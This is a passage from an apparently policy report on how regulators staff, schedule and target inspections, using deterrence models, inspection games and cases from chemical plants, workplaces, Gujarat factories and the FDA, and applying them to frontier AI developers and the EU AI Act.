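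The regulated industries pay for most of this oversight. Federal law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, and each power reactor pays more than $5 million a year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets almost all of its funding from the banks it supervises. A roofing contractor with six employees could not afford the fees that a company with billions in revenue can. Fees also protect inspectors from yearly cuts by the legislature, though they may make a regulator more reluctant to lose a company that pays them.

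Some laws set how often inspectors must visit. In the United States, federal inspectors must visit each underground mine four times a year and each surface mine twice, according to AIHA (2026), an association of occupational health professionals. But the Labor Department's inspector general found that the mine safety agency had dropped the mandatory inspections at 176 mines that its staff could not at first get into, and that these mines then went two to four years without one.

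| Regime | Sites | Inspections a year | Coverage | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplaces, federal and state (2025) | 8 to 12 million | 68,618 | 0.6 to 0.9% | 117 to 175 years |
| Foreign drug plants (2009) | 3,765 | 424 | 11% | 9 years |
| End-use checks on US exports (2023) | No count exists | About 1,500 | Unknown | Unknown |
| US underground mines | Not found | 4 per mine, by law | 100% | 3 months |
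| US nuclear plants | A little over 50 | Permanent presence | 100% | None |

The row for drug plants uses old figures because we did not find current official counts of both foreign plants and visits to them.

Inspectors can be at a site constantly and still not recognise what they see. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors were at the plant. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified it.

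The 65 OCC examiners at JPMorgan failed in a similar way in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of its regular reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had not followed up on signs of trouble. The examiners were already in the bank, but they relied on it to tell them which of its thousands of activities to look at.

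### The same count for AI

Frontier developers look closer in number to nuclear plants than to workplaces. No authority publishes a full list, but probably five to fifteen companies have models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California's SB 53 places its heavier duties on fewer companies, because its compute threshold is ten times higher and it adds a revenue threshold. That probably leaves fewer than ten, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

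Frontier AI developers already meet two of the three conditions that made resident inspectors affordable elsewhere. Each is large enough to pay for its own supervision, and there are few enough of them for permanent inspection teams. The third condition is a hazard comparable to that of sites with resident inspectors, and whether AI developers meet it is disputed.

The staff available is harder to establish, and the published figures do not count the same thing.

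| Body | Staff | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | All staff, including those who work on research funding and on promoting AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 (2025) | Technical staff, most of them in research and model testing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not found | |
| METR and Apollo Research | Not found | |

Only the AI Office has legal powers over developers. The British institute, the American centre and two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, depend on developers' consent to test models.

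If the British institute put all its technical staff on ten developers, each developer would get about ten people. The AI Office could in theory assign eight people to each of fifteen companies, but in practice it could assign far fewer, because many of its staff have other jobs and it must also deal with smaller model providers. By contrast, the OCC had 65 examiners in one bank. But a bank with a quarter of a million employees has many more separate activities to examine than an AI developer with a few thousand, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortage.

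The share of AI users that inspectors visit can't be calculated in a case like New York City's, where nobody knows how many employers the hiring law covers.

### How many auditors AI might need

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Public vs Private Bodies* that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI.

That number comes from a study of nine regimes in other industries, including aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The researchers ranked each regime by how critical its audits were, taking into account the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. They also ranked how far a few firms dominated each market. Public bodies tended to do more of the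 auditing themselves, and to employ more people for it, where both rankings were high.

Stein and colleagues then scaled the staff of each public body to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024:

scaled staff = agency's auditing staff × (AI industry revenue ÷ revenue of the agency's industry)

A hypothetical agency with 1,000 auditors for a $100 billion industry would correspond to 250 auditors for AI. If AI resembles the industries at the top of both rankings, the scaled auditor counts are in the hundreds.

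Revenue may not track the amount of auditing needed, a weakness the study acknowledges by calling its result a "first, simplistic estimate". If the AI industry's revenue grew to $100 billion, the formula would give four times as many auditors, even if the same ten companies were training the same number of models. The study also reports how many people comparable agencies employ, but it does not test whether that number is enough for them to do their job well.

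Counting the work directly gives another way to check the figure. Stein and colleagues assume that the most demanding audits may take up to a dozen people to gather evidence on a single threat, such as help with biological weapons. Suppose that ten developers each release two major models a year, that auditors examine four threats per model, and that each examination occupies twelve people for two months. Then

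10 × 2 × 4 × 12 × 2 = 1,920 person-months

or 160 full-time auditors, before anyone has inspected the developers' security, checked their internal models or managed the staff. If one month is enough for each threat, the number falls to 80. "Hundreds" therefore looks plausible for a body that does thorough testing itself, but it depends heavily on how long a thorough test takes.

A public body could manage with fewer inspectors if it left part of the work to others. Stein and colleagues propose that officials or publicly appointed experts run the tests that require access to a model's internals or to dangerous information. Private auditors, under public supervision, could assess company governance, do most security reviews and run standard benchmarks.

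More than 70 per cent of the people on the FDA's audit teams are technical specialists, because the agency judges complex products itself. A body that mainly supervises private auditors can employ more generalists. Developers compete with regulators for the same specialists, and several new models may arrive in the same month. Stein and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies whom the public body can call on at short notice.

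## How often a regulator must inspect to deter violations

Staffing estimates like these are based on the work that auditors would do. A regulator can also estimate how much inspection would make it unprofitable for companies to break the rules. That could be well short of full coverage, since the chance of being inspected may be enough to make a company comply.

### Gain, detection and penalty

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money. A company that weighs only money, and is indifferent to risk, will comply if

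gain from violating < detection probability × penalty

Inspections deter a company from a violation only if the probability of detection is higher than the company's gain from the violation divided by the penalty. The gain includes whatever the company saves by not complying.

The EU's AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €40 billion could gain €100 million by skipping required safety work. Its maximum fine is €1.2 billion, so to deter it the detection probability must exceed 100 / 1,200, or 8.3 per cent. Suppose a smaller provider, with a turnover of €200 million, could gain €5 million the same way. Three per cent of its turnover is only €6 million, so the €15 million cap applies and the detection probability must exceed 5 / 15, or 33 per cent. The hypothetical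 regime from the start of this report, which finds 7 per cent of violations, would narrowly fail to deter the larger provider. It could not deter the smaller one even by visiting every licensee, because that would raise detection only to 28 per cent.

Both thresholds assume that the regulator imposes the maximum fine whenever it finds a violation, which regulators seldom do. If the typical fine were a tenth of the maximum, the regulator would need to detect 83 per cent of violations to deter the larger provider. It could not deter the smaller one, because even a guaranteed fine of €1.5 million is less than a gain of €5 million. The Commission has been able to fine these providers only since August 2026, so nobody knows how close to the maximum its fines will be.

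Older regimes give reason for doubt. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites figures from Connecticut, where officials recorded about 800 pollution violations in an average year. They imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221 each, which comes to less than $6 per known violation.

A company may also lose customers or investors when a violation becomes public. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, add this loss to the fine. In their example, based on India's data protection law, compliance costs a firm 100 million rupees, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the damage to its reputation is 1 billion. A 2.9 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter the firm. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the chance would need to be 8 per cent.

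Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least when the chance of punishment is close to zero and the fine is large enough to make up for it, because inspections cost money and fines cost little to impose. But legislatures cap fines, and courts may find it unfair to impose a ruinous fine for an offence that is rarely punished. A larger fine also gives the company more reason to spend money on lawyers, and in one model that Heyes describes, this spending can cancel the benefit of the higher fine.

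Deterrence is also a matter of degree, because compliance costs some firms more than others. If these costs are spread evenly from zero to €10 million and the expected penalty is €3 million, 30 per cent of firms comply. Raising the expected penalty to €4 million increases that share to 40 per cent. The same increase would have no effect if no firm's costs lay between €3 million and €4 million.

### The inspection game

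In Becker's condition, the detection probability is fixed, but a regulator also reacts to what companies do. Game theorists have studied this interaction since the 1960s, at first for arms control (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

The smaller provider discussed earlier would gain €5 million from a violation and be fined €15 million if caught. In this example, a visit costs the regulator €1 million and always reveals a violation in time to prevent the harm, while a missed violation does €10 million of harm. The regulator cares about the harm and its own costs, and gets nothing from the fine. The table gives the payoffs in millions of euros.

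| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm 0, regulator −1 | Firm 0, regulator 0 |
| Firm violates | Firm −10, regulator −1 | Firm 5, regulator −10 |

In the only equilibrium, the regulator and the firm both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the firm violates if the regulator never inspects, which makes inspection worthwhile, and complies if the regulator always inspects, in which case the visits waste money.

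Let *q* be the chance of inspection and *v* the chance of a violation. The firm expects 5 − 15*q* from violating and nothing from complying, so it is indifferent when *q* = 1/3. The regulator loses 1 if it inspects and expects to lose 10*v* if it doesn't, so it is indifferent when *v* = 1/10. In general,

inspection rate = gain from violating ÷ fine

violation rate = cost of a visit ÷ harm that the visit prevents

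If the legislature doubles the fine to €30 million, the inspection rate halves to one in six and the violation rate stays at 10 per cent. The higher fine initially makes firms more careful, but visits then no longer repay their cost, so the regulator cuts them until violating is as attractive as before. If inspections instead become cheaper, at €0.5 million a visit, the violation rate falls to 5 per cent and the inspection rate does not change.

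In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same pattern for training AI models, with one model solving problems and another deciding whether to audit its answers. The equilibrium share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. They adjust the rewards during training because they find that the two models will not generally settle at this equilibrium. A regulator and an industry might likewise alternate between lax and strict periods.

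The result that fines don't reduce violations depends mainly on the assumption that the regulator decides afresh each time whether a visit is worth its cost. A regulator that can commit in advance does better. In the example, if it commits to visiting slightly more than a third of firms, every firm complies. The visits cost about €0.33 million per firm, compared with an expected loss of €1 million per firm at the equilibrium without commitment. With commitment, a higher fine helps, because the regulator can promise fewer visits and still get full compliance. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) reaches a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party acts legally as long as some visits remain.

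A regulator's promise to keep inspecting is hard to keep, because when inspections deter violations, inspectors find none, and legislators may conclude that they can cut the budget. A legal minimum number of inspections, like the one for American mines, makes the promise more credible, although the mine agency skipped some of its required visits.

### Inspecting the same firm again

A regulator that misses a fault this year may find it next year. Suppose a firm has *n* controls, such as access restrictions or safety tests, and an auditor examines *m* of them in each cycle. If one control is faulty and the auditor recognises a fault in an examined control with probability *d*, the chance of finding it within *c* cycles is

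1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)^*c*

Darapaneni and colleagues use 20 controls, with 8 examined per cycle and a recognition rate of 0.8. The chance of detecting a violation in a given control is 0.8 × 8 / 20 = 0.32 in one cycle and 1 − 0.68³ = 0.686 over three.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws a new random sample each cycle, that recognition is independent from one cycle to the next, and that the firm leaves the fault uncorrected. Recognition is unlikely to be independent if auditors keep using the same methods. Suppose they always recognise the same 80 per cent of faults and never the rest. Detection over three cycles then falls to 63 per cent, and it can never exceed 80 per cent. Rotating through the controls instead of drawing them at random would cover all 20 within three cycles and raise detection to 80 per cent, but the firm could work out which controls would not be examined in a given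 cycle.

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that regulators should raise the recognition rate or choose controls better instead of adding auditors, but their formula doesn't support this as a general rule. Perfect recognition would raise detection in one cycle from 32 to 40 per cent, and so would examining 10 controls instead of 8, so the better option depends on what each costs.

The recognition rate also depends on the firm. Heyes describes his earlier model, in which firms can spend money to make themselves harder to inspect, for example by adding harmless "sanitized areas" to a plant for inspectors to look at. More frequent inspections make this spending more worthwhile and may even worsen the firm's conduct, while more thorough inspections make it less worthwhile. He therefore recommends fewer and more thorough visits where hiding is easy. This would apply to an AI developer that could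 prepare a clean version of a system for inspectors.

Repeated inspection deters violations that yield a single gain much better than those that yield a gain every year. The smaller provider discussed above has a 32 per cent chance of detection each year. If it gains €5 million once by skipping a test, and the fault persists for three annual cycles, its expected fine is 0.686 × €15 million, or €10.3 million, which is enough to deter it. But if it gains €5 million every year until inspectors catch it, its expected gain over the three years is €10.7 million, which exceeds the expected fine. A fine that grows with the length of the violation would correct this.

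### Inspecting past violators more often

Becker's condition implies that Connecticut's polluters should hardly have complied. Yet firms in many regimes seem to comply most of the time even though officials rarely punish them. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offered an explanation in which the regulator uses a firm's record to decide how often to inspect it.

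The regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. It moves a firm from the lenient group to the strict one if it catches the firm violating, and a firm in the strict group can earn its way back by passing an inspection. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these figures, in experimental dollars:

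| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine | 50 | 300 |
| Average fine per round for a constant violator | 10 | 150 |
| Result of an inspection | Violators move to the strict group | Compliant firms have a 90% chance of returning |

A firm in the strict group can save money by complying even when compliance costs more than the average fine. Suppose that compliance costs 200 a round and the average fine in the strict group is 150. Becker's condition predicts that firms will violate, but a firm that keeps violating stays in the strict group and pays 150 a round on average. If it complies, it has a 45 per cent chance each round of returning to the lenient group, where violating costs only 10 a round on average. On average, it complies for about 2.2 rounds, then violates for about five rounds in the lenient group before inspectors catch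 it again. This costs about 68 a round averaged over both groups, less than half of what it would pay by always violating in the strict group.

In the long run, firms comply about 31 per cent of the time and the regulator inspects 29 per cent of them per round. If it inspected all firms equally and fined violators 300, it would have to inspect at least 67 per cent of firms before any firm with these costs complied. The regulator can increase compliance by keeping firms in the strict group longer. If firms had a 25 per cent chance of leaving that group after a clean inspection, and discounted future rounds as in the experiment, they would comply about 62 per cent of the time, with an average of 38 per cent inspected per round. If the chance of leaving were below about 22 per cent, however, it would be too uncertain to motivate compliance, and firms would violate in both groups.

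The model therefore produces partial compliance, in which firms that inspectors have recently caught comply and firms with clean records violate.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make repeated choices under these rules. In the strict group, with the figures above, 37 per cent of choices were violations, although the model predicts none. When the chance of return fell to 10 per cent, violations rose to 49 per cent, although the model predicts 100 per cent. The students responded to the incentives, but less sharply than the model predicts. Even when compliance cost only 7 and was clearly the cheaper choice, about one choice in six was a violation.

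There is less field evidence, because nobody observes the conduct of firms that inspectors don't visit. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's study of American pulp and paper mills, which found that regulators inspected mills more often for one or two quarters after a violation. Eckert's study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections reduced later violations, but only slightly.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration under asymmetric information*, objects that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman offer a rival explanation for the high compliance, which is that a regulator may tolerate violations of one rule in return for compliance with another. Suppose each of two rules costs a firm 15 to follow and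 the maximum fine for breaking either is 10. The firm will break both, even if the regulator punishes every violation. If the regulator agrees to overlook one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm pays 15 to comply instead of 20 in fines, so it obeys one rule instead of neither. The same offer would reduce compliance among firms that would otherwise have followed both rules.

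Some of the high reported compliance may not be real. Heyes notes that regulators usually presume a firm is compliant until they prove a violation, and he cites a 1979 government estimate that only 3 per cent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. The compliance rate also depends on whether it is measured by how many sources ever violate or by how much time they spend in violation. Another early American study found that 65 per cent of industrial sources violated air pollution limits at some point, but that they were in violation only 11 per cent of the time.

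### Applying the models to AI

Harrington's scheme suits AI users better than frontier developers. An authority with thousands of employers on its register can leave most of them alone and threaten violators with frequent visits. A regulator that already examines its ten developers continuously has little leniency to withdraw. Even for users, the scheme needs a record of past inspections and a register that firms can't stay off. Private lawsuits, which New York's proposed POWER Act would allow, could also weaken the scheme. Heyes points out that a regulator may overlook a first violation because the prospect of further leniency encourages compliance, and a private suit would remove that leniency.

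A fine cannot take more from a company than its assets. If the smaller provider had only €10 million to lose, the detection probability would have to exceed 50 per cent instead of 33 per cent. Heyes cites evidence that large American corporations placed their riskiest activities in subsidiaries with few assets. Whether an AI developer could gain from doing the same depends on whether the law counts the whole group's turnover and assets.

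Fines also fail if being first to build a powerful model is worth more than the largest possible penalty. Suppose that the provider with €40 billion in turnover could gain €5 billion by releasing a model before its rivals. Its maximum fine is €1.2 billion, so even certain detection would not deter it. The regulator would have to take away the gain as well, for instance by ordering the company to withdraw the model. If that removed the whole gain, the condition for compliance would become

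detection probability > gain ÷ (gain + fine)

which is 5 / 6.2, or 81 per cent. A withdrawal order might not remove the whole gain, because the company could already have used the model to build its successor. Inspections may still reduce the pressure to race. A developer that cuts corners because it expects its rivals to do so has less reason to if it can see that inspectors are checking them all.

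Some violations are mistakes. A developer that doesn't know its safety test is faulty can't weigh the gain against the fine, although the prospect of a fine may lead it to check its tests more carefully. Very high fines can also discourage a company from reporting a fault it discovers. If the fine is €10 million and the chance of detection is 30 per cent, staying silent costs the company €3 million on average. A company that weighs only money will report the fault only if the penalty for reported faults is lower than that, and lower still if reporting obliges it to make expensive repairs. A strict group that firms can never leave is also dangerous, because if inspectors sometimes wrongly find violations, every firm eventually ends up in it.

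The models are least suitable where the harm is catastrophic and irreversible. A low violation rate may be acceptable for labelling errors, but if each of ten developers independently had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 9.6 per cent a year. A fine would not repair the damage, and there might be no one able to collect it.

Timing matters as much as the chance of detection. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses agreements with a "critical time", the time within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. Suppose a developer needs three months to turn a forbidden training run into a model that thieves could steal or that could cause harm by itself. An inspector who comes once a year has a 25 per cent chance of arriving within those three months if the run starts at a random moment, and no chance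 if the developer knows the schedule and starts just after a visit. Visits every three months would fall within the critical time, but the inspectors would still have to recognise the run and have the power to stop it.

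## Random selection and risk-based targeting by the regulator

A developer can time a violation around inspections only if it can predict them, so a regulator has good reason to choose the dates at random. The regulator can also choose at random which firms, sites or models to examine. The main alternative is to inspect where violations seem most likely or most harmful, and many regulators combine the two approaches.

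### How the two rules work

*Random selection* needs only a register of facilities. The regulator decides how many visits it can make and draws that many entries at random. It may give some entries, such as large plants, a higher chance of selection, as long as it records the chance for each entry. It can use the results to estimate how common violations are across the whole register, including at facilities nobody visited.

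*Risk-based targeting* needs more data than random selection. The regulator collects facts about each candidate, such as its size, products, accidents, complaints and past inspection results. It combines them into a score, using either a formula written by officials or a statistical model fitted to earlier inspections, and visits the candidates with the highest scores. If the score predicts violations better than chance, inspectors will find more violations per visit than they would by choosing at random, but they will learn little about the candidates with low scores.

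A model fitted to past inspections has the same gaps in coverage as those inspections. Suppose inspectors have visited only large factories for years. The data then contain no violations at small workshops, and the model may give workshops low risk scores for that reason alone. Inspectors then skip the workshops and record no violations there, so the next year's scores are the same.

Random visits can break this circle. Suppose the regulator inspects 20 workshops a year, chosen at random, and its inspectors recognise every violation they encounter. If a fifth of all workshops are in violation, the chance that inspectors find no violations in 20 visits is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, so the regulator would almost certainly discover its mistake within a year. If they find none, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 14 per cent of workshops are in violation.

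The regulator can also combine random selection with risk-based targeting by giving firms with high risk scores a higher chance of being drawn and all other firms a small chance. The table shows a hypothetical register of 1,000 firms.

| Group | Firms | Chance of a visit | Visits | Violators found | Estimated violators in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 200 | 50% | 100 | 40 | 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80 |
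| Low score | 800 | 5% | 40 | 4 | 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 |

Inspectors found violations at 44 of the 140 firms they visited, or 31 per cent. After correcting for firms' unequal chances of selection, the regulator would estimate that 160 of the 1,000 firms, or 16 per cent, are in violation, and that half of those 160 have low scores. The estimate for the low-score group is rough because it depends on only four cases, but without the 40 visits to that group the regulator would have no estimate for it.

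### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also visits ordinary chemical plants. Most of these are "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's control lists but may have equipment that could produce weapons. According to OPCW (2025), 80 countries had 4,441 such sites subject to inspection at the end of 2024, and inspectors visited 137 of them that year, or 3 per cent. At that rate, each site would be inspected once every 32 years on average.

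The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the OPCW to select these sites at random, weighted by a fair geographical spread, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals by member states. A government can't choose which of its declared sites go into the draw, whereas the nuclear-weapon states decide which sites to offer international inspectors.

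The treaty also limits each site to two of these visits a year. Each country has an annual cap of three visits plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20 visits, whichever is lower. The cap also covers sites that handle the class of listed chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. A country with 40 sites can receive up to five visits, while a country with 1,000 can receive 20, or 2 per cent of its sites. Inspectors must give at least five days' notice and leave after 24 hours unless the country agrees to an extension.

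When these inspections began in 2000, the OPCW first drew a country, with the same chance for each, and then a site within it, as OPCW's *Introduction Site Selection* explains. The only plant in one country was therefore 1,000 times as likely to receive a visit as any single plant in a country with 1,000. Sengupta (2018) notes that inspectors had visited 521 of more than 4,560 sites by the end of 2007, and that member states had long argued about the method. Since 2008 the OPCW has drawn sites in a single step. The current version, from OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), works as follows:

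1. The OPCW gives each site a relevance score. More plants on the site and a longer time since the last visit raise the score. So do certain product groups, mid-sized output, and chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which many chemical weapons also contain.
2. It sorts each country's uninspected sites into thirds by score. The top thirds of all countries together form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.
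3. It reserves some inspections for pool D. Of the rest, it assigns 85 per cent to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C.
4. It draws sites from each pool by lot, with chances that depend on the site's country and score.

For the draw, each country receives two kinds of points in each pool:

geographical points = 1 + ½ √(number of the country's sites in the pool)

technical points = 1 + ½ √(sum of those sites' scores)

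A country's chance of selection is the average of its share of the geographical points and its share of the technical points. In a pool of two countries, one with 4 sites and one with 100, where every site has a score of 9, the small country has 2 of the 8 geographical points and 4 of the 20 technical points. Its chance is therefore the average of 25 and 20 per cent, or 22.5 per cent. Each of its sites has a 5.6 per cent chance in a single draw, compared with 0.8 per cent for each site in the large country. The square roots thus spread inspections over more countries, but they also make a site's chance depend heavily on which country it is in.

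They also weaken the targeting. In OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), sites with high scores made up 22 per cent of those open to inspection in 2022 but 40 per cent of the planned inspections. Almost all of this difference came from the division into pools. Within pool A, low-scoring sites made up 14 per cent of the candidates but 25 per cent of the planned inspections, probably because the formula favours small countries, where a site can rank in the top third and still have a low score. The OPCW's secretariat had already written in OPCW (2021) that the calculation should be improved to target the most relevant sites within each pool.

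The treaty's caps on inspections in each country also shift inspections away from countries with many sites. In some countries the draw for 2022 selected more sites than the treaty allows, so the OPCW moved the surplus inspections elsewhere. Asian countries had 59 per cent of the sites but 51 per cent of the planned inspections. The OPCW expects that four or five countries will still have many uninspected sites when nearly all the others have none.

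The method leaves out proposals by member states because the states have never agreed how to make them. The treaty required them to settle this in its third year, around 2000, and the OPCW still called its method "interim" in 2023. A proposal would let a government with intelligence about a suspicious plant raise that plant's chance of a visit without publicly accusing anyone, but it would also let a government harass a rival's industry. According to a leaked cable from the US Embassy The Hague (2004), Italy warned at a 2004 meeting that the process could become politicised if states could allot points against individual countries.

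A government that suspects another of a violation can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site at short notice. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) records 4,891 industry inspections by August 2025 but no requests for a challenge inspection. Governments may hold back because they fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Being randomly selected for inspection doesn't imply suspicion, which probably helps explain why states accept so many of these visits.

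The results of the lottery give only limited reassurance. The OPCW made 200 industry inspections of all kinds in 2024 and recorded no "uncertainties", though 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led it to ask for fuller declarations. Inspectors took samples for analysis during only six. Even if every site had an equal chance of being selected and inspectors missed nothing, 137 clean visits would be consistent with violations at up to 2 per cent of sites, or almost 100 plants.

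The draw also covers only the sites that governments declare. The OPCW never managed to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, and it says the former government repeatedly tried to mislead it about a secret weapons programme.

### Workplaces

Regulators can also use lotteries to measure whether inspections work. Simply comparing inspected and uninspected firms can badly mislead, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). Suppose a factory usually has two serious injuries a year. Inspectors come after a bad year with five, and the next year the number returns to two. Injuries would have fallen without the visit, but a simple comparison would make it look as if the inspection had cut them by 60 per cent.

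California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said the team had found no effect on jobs or wages and no harm to sales, credit ratings or firms' survival.

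The study measures how an inspection affects the workplace that receives it. It can't measure how far the threat of inspection deters other workplaces, because both groups faced the same threat. The programme's total benefit could therefore be larger than these figures suggest. The effect of an inspection may be smaller in safer industries, which were not in the random draw.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, asked which workplaces the federal agency OSHA should inspect. They studied a programme that listed dangerous workplaces and randomly assigned some of the inspections. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 per cent reduction. This implies that a typical workplace in the programme would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that period.

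Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to test other selection rules on the same data. One rule picks the workplaces where the model predicts the most injuries, and another picks those where it predicts that a visit would prevent the most. If a visit would prevent 2 of 50 injuries at a steelworks and 5 of 30 at a warehouse, the first rule picks the steelworks and the second picks the warehouse. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the second rule, and nearly as many with the first. A regulator could therefore get most of the gain by predicting only the number of injuries, which is simpler than predicting how many a visit would prevent.

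Without the lottery, researchers could not have separated the effect of an inspection from the circumstances that led to it. The lottery covered only workplaces already on OSHA's list, so applying the results elsewhere requires further assumptions, which Johnson and colleagues examine in an appendix. Employers could also respond to a new rule by reporting fewer injuries. In an article, the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, says that targeting by injury rate alone already sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully and leads it to miss dangerous ones that report inaccurately or have been lucky so far. It suggests adding other warning signs, such as financial trouble or violations of other agencies' rules.

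### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Inspectors' own judgement did much better than a lottery in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's environmental regulator, which normally decided for itself which plants to visit. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits by lot. The remaining plants served as a comparison group. (A separate experiment in Gujarat changed how plants' private auditors were chosen and paid.)

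The extra visits raised compliance only slightly. Plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution limits. But Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, those emitting over five times the legal limit.

The researchers attribute this to poor targeting. When the regulator could choose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on a few. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

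The regulator did this even though its information about pollution was poor. To see how this is possible, suppose 5 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and inspectors can make 20 visits. Visiting plants at random would find one of the five on average. If officials instead visited 20 suspects, including three of the five, they would find three times as many, even though the other 17 suspects were not extreme polluters.

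Penalties also mattered. According to Duflo and colleagues, the costs of regulation fell mainly on extremely polluting plants. Plants therefore had little reason to change when inspectors on a random visit found a moderate violation. Random visits might have worked better if the regulator had also punished ordinary violations.

The Californian and Indian results are compatible. California randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries, where an average visit could do some good, whereas in Gujarat most of the change the regulator could achieve was at a few plants. Random selection wastes the most visits when serious violations are rare and officials have some idea where to find them. Serious violations may well be rare in AI, but a new authority has few past inspections to help it find them.

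### One-day visits to low-risk plants

Regulators can also use risk scores to decide how long an inspection lasts. In May 2026 the FDA announced a pilot of one-day inspections at plants and research sites that an AI tool had rated lower-risk. Richardson and Snow report that the selection criteria are product type, past inspection results and how the site operates. Complex products and sites with serious earlier findings still get a full inspection. Inspectors can extend a visit if they find something significant, and they don't have to tell the firm on arrival that they plan to stay only a day.

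The FDA had completed about 46 of these one-day visits by late April, and most ended without a call for action. The tool may have correctly picked safe sites, or a day may have been too short to find the faults. Suppose 10 per cent of the selected sites have a serious fault, and a full inspection finds such a fault 80 per cent of the time and a one-day visit 30 per cent of the time. Then 46 one-day visits would find one or two faults, and 46 full inspections would find about four. An agency with results only from the one-day visits might conclude the sites were safer than they are.

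The FDA also feeds the results back into its risk models. If a short visit misses faults, the site may keep its low risk score and so get another short visit. The FDA could check for this by giving full inspections to a random sample of the sites its tool selects. It planned to judge the pilot, which was due to run until the end of September, by the length of visits, how often inspectors extended them, and how useful the findings were. None of these measures would reveal a fault that both the tool and the inspector had missed.

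The agency has not disclosed which AI tool it uses, what data go into the score or which scores count as low risk. This secrecy makes the score harder for firms to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether whole groups of plants get lighter inspections without good reason.

### How the EU chooses which models to evaluate

Articles 90 to 92 of the EU's AI Act set up a series of steps in which the Commission, acting through its AI Office, looks more closely at a general-purpose model when it has a reason to. The Act has no provision for selecting these models at random.

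The Commission usually starts with Article 91, which lets it request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may talk to the provider first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

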